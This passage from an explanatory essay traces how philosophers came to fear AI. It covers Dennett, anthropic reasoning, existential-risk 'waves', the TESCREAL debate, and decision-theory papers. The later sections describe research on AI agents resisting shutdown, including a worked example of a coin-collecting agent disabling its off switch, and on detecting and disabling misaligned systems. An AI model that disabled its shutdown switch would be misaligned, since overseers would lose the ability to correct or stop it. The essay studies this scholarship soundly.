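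According to Awret, Dennett's contribution to the symposium on Chalmers's article set the singularity aside and attacked Chalmers's view that consciousness is a further fact beyond the workings of the brain. In a 2015 essay, *The Singularity: An Urban Legend?*, Dennett complained that alarm about superintelligence was distracting people from the nearer danger of handing control to machines that can't think.

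By 2023 he had a more specific fear. He argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an article for *The Atlantic*, that AI lets anyone create fake people who pass for real ones online, and that this threatens human freedom as well as the economy. He thought conversation, like money, is useful only while most of it is genuine. If citizens can't tell whom they are dealing with, they can't trust what they hear, and democracy needs them to be reasonably well informed. He wanted governments to punish people who make or pass on counterfeit people, much as they punish forgers, and to require something like the hidden patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

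This fear comes directly from his philosophy. Dennett was known for the "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. It works on people, dogs and chess computers. A fluent chatbot also prompts us to take this stance, and Dennett thought we could hardly resist.

Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser had tried something close to this with Dennett himself. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they trained a language model on his writings and asked both him and the model ten philosophical questions. Experts on his work then tried to pick his answer to each question from a set of five, the other four of which came from the model. They were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

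Dennett's case is therefore evidence that earlier research influenced philosophers' worries about AI, but not in a way that can be predicted from their field alone. His theory of mind shaped his worry at least as much as Chalmers's theory shaped his, yet knowing that both came from the philosophy of mind wouldn't tell us what either would worry about. The date probably mattered too. Chalmers wrote when chatbots were poor, while Dennett wrote a few months after ChatGPT became famous.

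Anthropic reasoning led to an even wider range of conclusions. Richard Gott, who published his own version of the doomsday argument, concluded that we should settle Mars soon, because a species on two planets is harder to wipe out. The physicist Frank Tipler, co-author of a book on the anthropic principle, thought that an intelligence explosion was both inevitable and necessary. As Awret summarises it, Tipler argued that the universe will eventually contract, that only an intelligence explosion could keep its disorder within limits, and that ordinary biological life couldn't survive the heat and pressure. Tipler concluded that we must upload ourselves or build hardier minds. Most cosmologists now think that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which undercuts his premise that it will contract. Tipler and Leslie both reasoned about the place of observers in the cosmos, but Leslie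 saw our replacement by machines as a possible catastrophe, while Tipler saw it as close to a law of nature.

The closest comparison is between Price and Hilary Greaves, who both worked on time in the philosophy of physics. Price studied its direction, and Greaves published a paper with Frank Arntzenius in 2009 on what it means to reverse time in the theory of electromagnetism. Beard and Torres report that she later moved to moral philosophy to increase her impact on the world. She came to defend strong longtermism, while Price began with a case that didn't depend on how many future people there would be.

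Parfit's question about the loss of future generations didn't have to lead to AI either. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argued that our reasons to care about them come largely from what we already value. Much of what we do, from cancer research to teaching, would seem less worthwhile if we knew humanity was about to end. That gives us strong reasons to want humanity to survive, but no reason to create as many people as possible. A reader who starts from Scheffler's view may fear extinction as much as Beckstead does without basing that fear on the number of people who could live in the future.

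We can't tell from these examples what caused what, because there are too few of them and too much varies at once. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves had different training but were at the same university. Price and Greaves had similar training but joined different circles, about seven years apart. We also know about these people mainly because they wrote about AI or humanity's future, which is a selection effect of the kind Bostrom warned about. Suppose 300 people have published on anthropic reasoning and five of them went on to worry about AI. To judge whether five is a lot, we would have to compare them with philosophers who had never heard of anthropic reasoning, and nobody has counted how many of those came to worry about AI.

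### Three waves

Beard and Torres attribute the differences to when people were working. They divide research on existential risk into three "waves", each with its own definitions, values and methods.

They date the first to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its values were transhumanist and broadly utilitarian. Its researchers studied one cause at a time, such as an asteroid or a badly programmed machine, and looked for a way to interrupt the chain of events leading from it to catastrophe.

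The second wave came with effective altruism after 2009. Effective altruists didn't have to be transhumanists, but they still aimed to produce as much value as possible and relied heavily on expected value. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord even proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If a world dictatorship had a 10 per cent chance of ever ending, Bostrom's definition would make its rise an existential catastrophe or not depending on whether it ended. On the newer definition, it would be a catastrophe as soon as the dictator took over, because about 90 per cent of the expected value would be gone.

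Researchers in the third wave look at whole systems. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh, whose 2014 paper is one of Beard and Torres's early examples, asked how much change human society can absorb before it suffers abrupt or irreversible harm. On this approach, a risk depends on how exposed and how badly prepared we are, as well as on the hazard itself. Applied to AI, the approach draws attention to dangers that arise before any machine escapes control. Its supporters also accept a wider range of moral views than the earlier researchers did.

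This history explains some things that separate routes into the field can't. Ord had written with Bostrom before effective altruism existed, but his work on existential risk used that movement's tools, and the waves help to show why the tools changed. They also explain the timing, because effective altruists brought money and recruits. Beard and Torres list both Bostrom's institute and Price's centre among the organisations that effective altruists supported. A philosopher who became interested in 2016 could apply for a job, without having to find his own way into the subject as he would have in 1996.

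The waves explain less about why any particular person took up AI risk. Leslie's book came out six years before the first wave began. Price's centre was founded in the middle of the second, but his argument was neither transhumanist nor utilitarian. Beard and Torres warn that the waves aren't social groups, and that many scholars have moved between them without changing their minds much. They also trace the fear of autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, which predates all the waves.

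### One ideology or several

Émile Torres, once a longtermist, went much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team. Gebru and Torres argued that a single family of ideologies drives both the race to build human-level AI and much of the talk about its dangers. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope of spreading through space and transforming it), rationalism (here, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism.

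According to Gebru and Torres, these movements share members, funders and a dream of a technological utopia, and descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he thought this would happen too slowly to matter. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s.

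Gebru and Torres also objected on practical grounds that engineers can't properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because it has no definite purpose. They wanted developers to build narrower systems for specific tasks, and thought that talk of future extinction drew attention away from the people AI was already harming.

The bundle explains why the same network produced both the warnings and some of the leading companies, a fact the philosophers' biographies leave out. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Summit, the conference that had spurred Chalmers to write his article. Tallinn, who alarmed Price in the taxi, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

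The theory does less well at explaining why philosophers came to fear AI. Torres and Gebru were already using the term "TESCREAL" in 2023, when James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* that transhumanists have come from the left as well as the right and don't share a programme. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objected that the label lumps together people who disagree about most of what matters. Some want superintelligence as soon as possible, and others want governments to ban it.

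The charge that these ideas descend from eugenics is also a weaker objection to the argument than it seems. It may be a good reason to examine what Bostrom meant by humanity's "potential", and who gets to decide which futures count as desirable. But a person who finds transhumanism repellent can accept all four steps of the common argument, and would have an extra reason to be afraid. Leslie disliked the idea of machines replacing us, and Rees came to the subject as a scientist worried about weapons and disease. The TESCREAL bundle fits Bostrom well, Ord and MacAskill partly, and Price hardly at all, except through Jaan Tallinn, with whom he once shared a taxi.

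### Philosophers who arrived from 2023

By 2023 the argument about AI risk was famous, so philosophers new to the subject didn't have to discover it. They all had the same argument in front of them and could choose which part to examine, which makes them a better test of how philosophers' earlier training affects their work on AI risk.

Some philosophers had already come to AI risk from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists a 2021 editorial by Price called "Decision theory and the future of AI". In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, paid a group of philosophers, including Elliott Thornley, J. Dmitri Gallow and Simon Goldstein, to spend several months on the subject.

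Thornley had published on population ethics. One problem in that field is how to compare a world with the same world plus one extra person whose life is middling. Some philosophers say the larger world is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, and not exactly as good either. On their view, this gap in the ranking may remain even if the extra life is made slightly happier. If the two worlds had been exactly equal, that improvement would make the larger one better.

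In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley addressed step 4, the claim that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off. He proved that agents that meet some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to stop people from pressing the off switch, or to make them press it, even when they have to give something up to do so. Such results depend partly on the condition that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, so Thornley proposed dropping that condition. His machine would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

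Suppose a machine collects coins. It will end up with 2 if people switch it off early and 10 if they don't. There is a 50 per cent chance that they will switch it off, and it can spend one coin to disable the switch. An ordinary coin-maximiser compares an average of 6 coins with a certain 9 and disables the switch. Thornley's machine compares runs only with others of the same length. Disabling the switch would leave it one coin poorer whether the run is short or long, so it leaves the switch alone.

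A gap in a machine's preferences would keep it from caring how long it runs better than indifference would. If the machine were exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, adding an extra coin to either would make it prefer that one.

Thornley and several colleagues tested a way to train such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their simple programs moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed the end of the run. The reward shrank each time a program repeated the same length of run. The programs learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose roughly at random between short and long runs. They are far simpler than a system that can plan over months and work out what its trainers are trying to do. A system that is indifferent to being shut down may also do a lot of damage before anyone shuts it down.

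Economists had studied incomplete preferences for decades, so someone could have reached Thornley's idea without working on population ethics. But a person who has spent years studying incomplete rankings is likely to notice when an argument relies on a complete one.

Gallow came from decision theory and the philosophy of causation, and he challenged the same step in a different way. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he asked what would happen if a perfectly rational agent's desires were chosen at random. In a single choice between staying on and being switched off, there is no general reason to expect the agent to prefer staying on, because as many possible sets of desires favour being switched off as favour staying on.

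He did find some biases. Such an agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires, and keep its options open. To illustrate the last bias, suppose the agent can either settle for one particular outcome now or wait and choose among nine others. If its ranking of all ten is random, its favourite is among the nine 90 per cent of the time, so it will usually wait.

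Gallow found no comparable bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list of useful means, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. That conclusion may be too reassuring, because a machine that has been switched off can't choose anything, so over a long series of decisions a preference for keeping options open could look a lot like a preference for survival. Companies also don't pick a machine's goals at random. Gallow's result shows that the step doesn't follow from rationality alone, and the rest of the argument depends on which goals training produces.

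Adam Bales, another decision theorist, worked at Greaves's Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Much of this literature rests on the assumption that an advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales argued that this reasoning fails, but that we can learn something about how to model such systems from the way it fails.

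Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and John Hawthorne, whose earlier work was mostly on language and knowledge, took a broader view. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), they reduced the argument to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then distinguished four ways we might survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming so powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would.

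Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of destruction at about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent. Optimists therefore need only modest confidence in several different safeguards, while a confident pessimist has to be confident that each of the four would fail.

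Each author's training shows in the premise he chose and the tools he used to examine it. It explains much less about why he was working on AI. Many other philosophers knew just as much about incomplete preferences and kept writing about other subjects. Thornley, Gallow and Goldstein had a fellowship, and Bales had a post at an institute that effective altruists had helped to fund.
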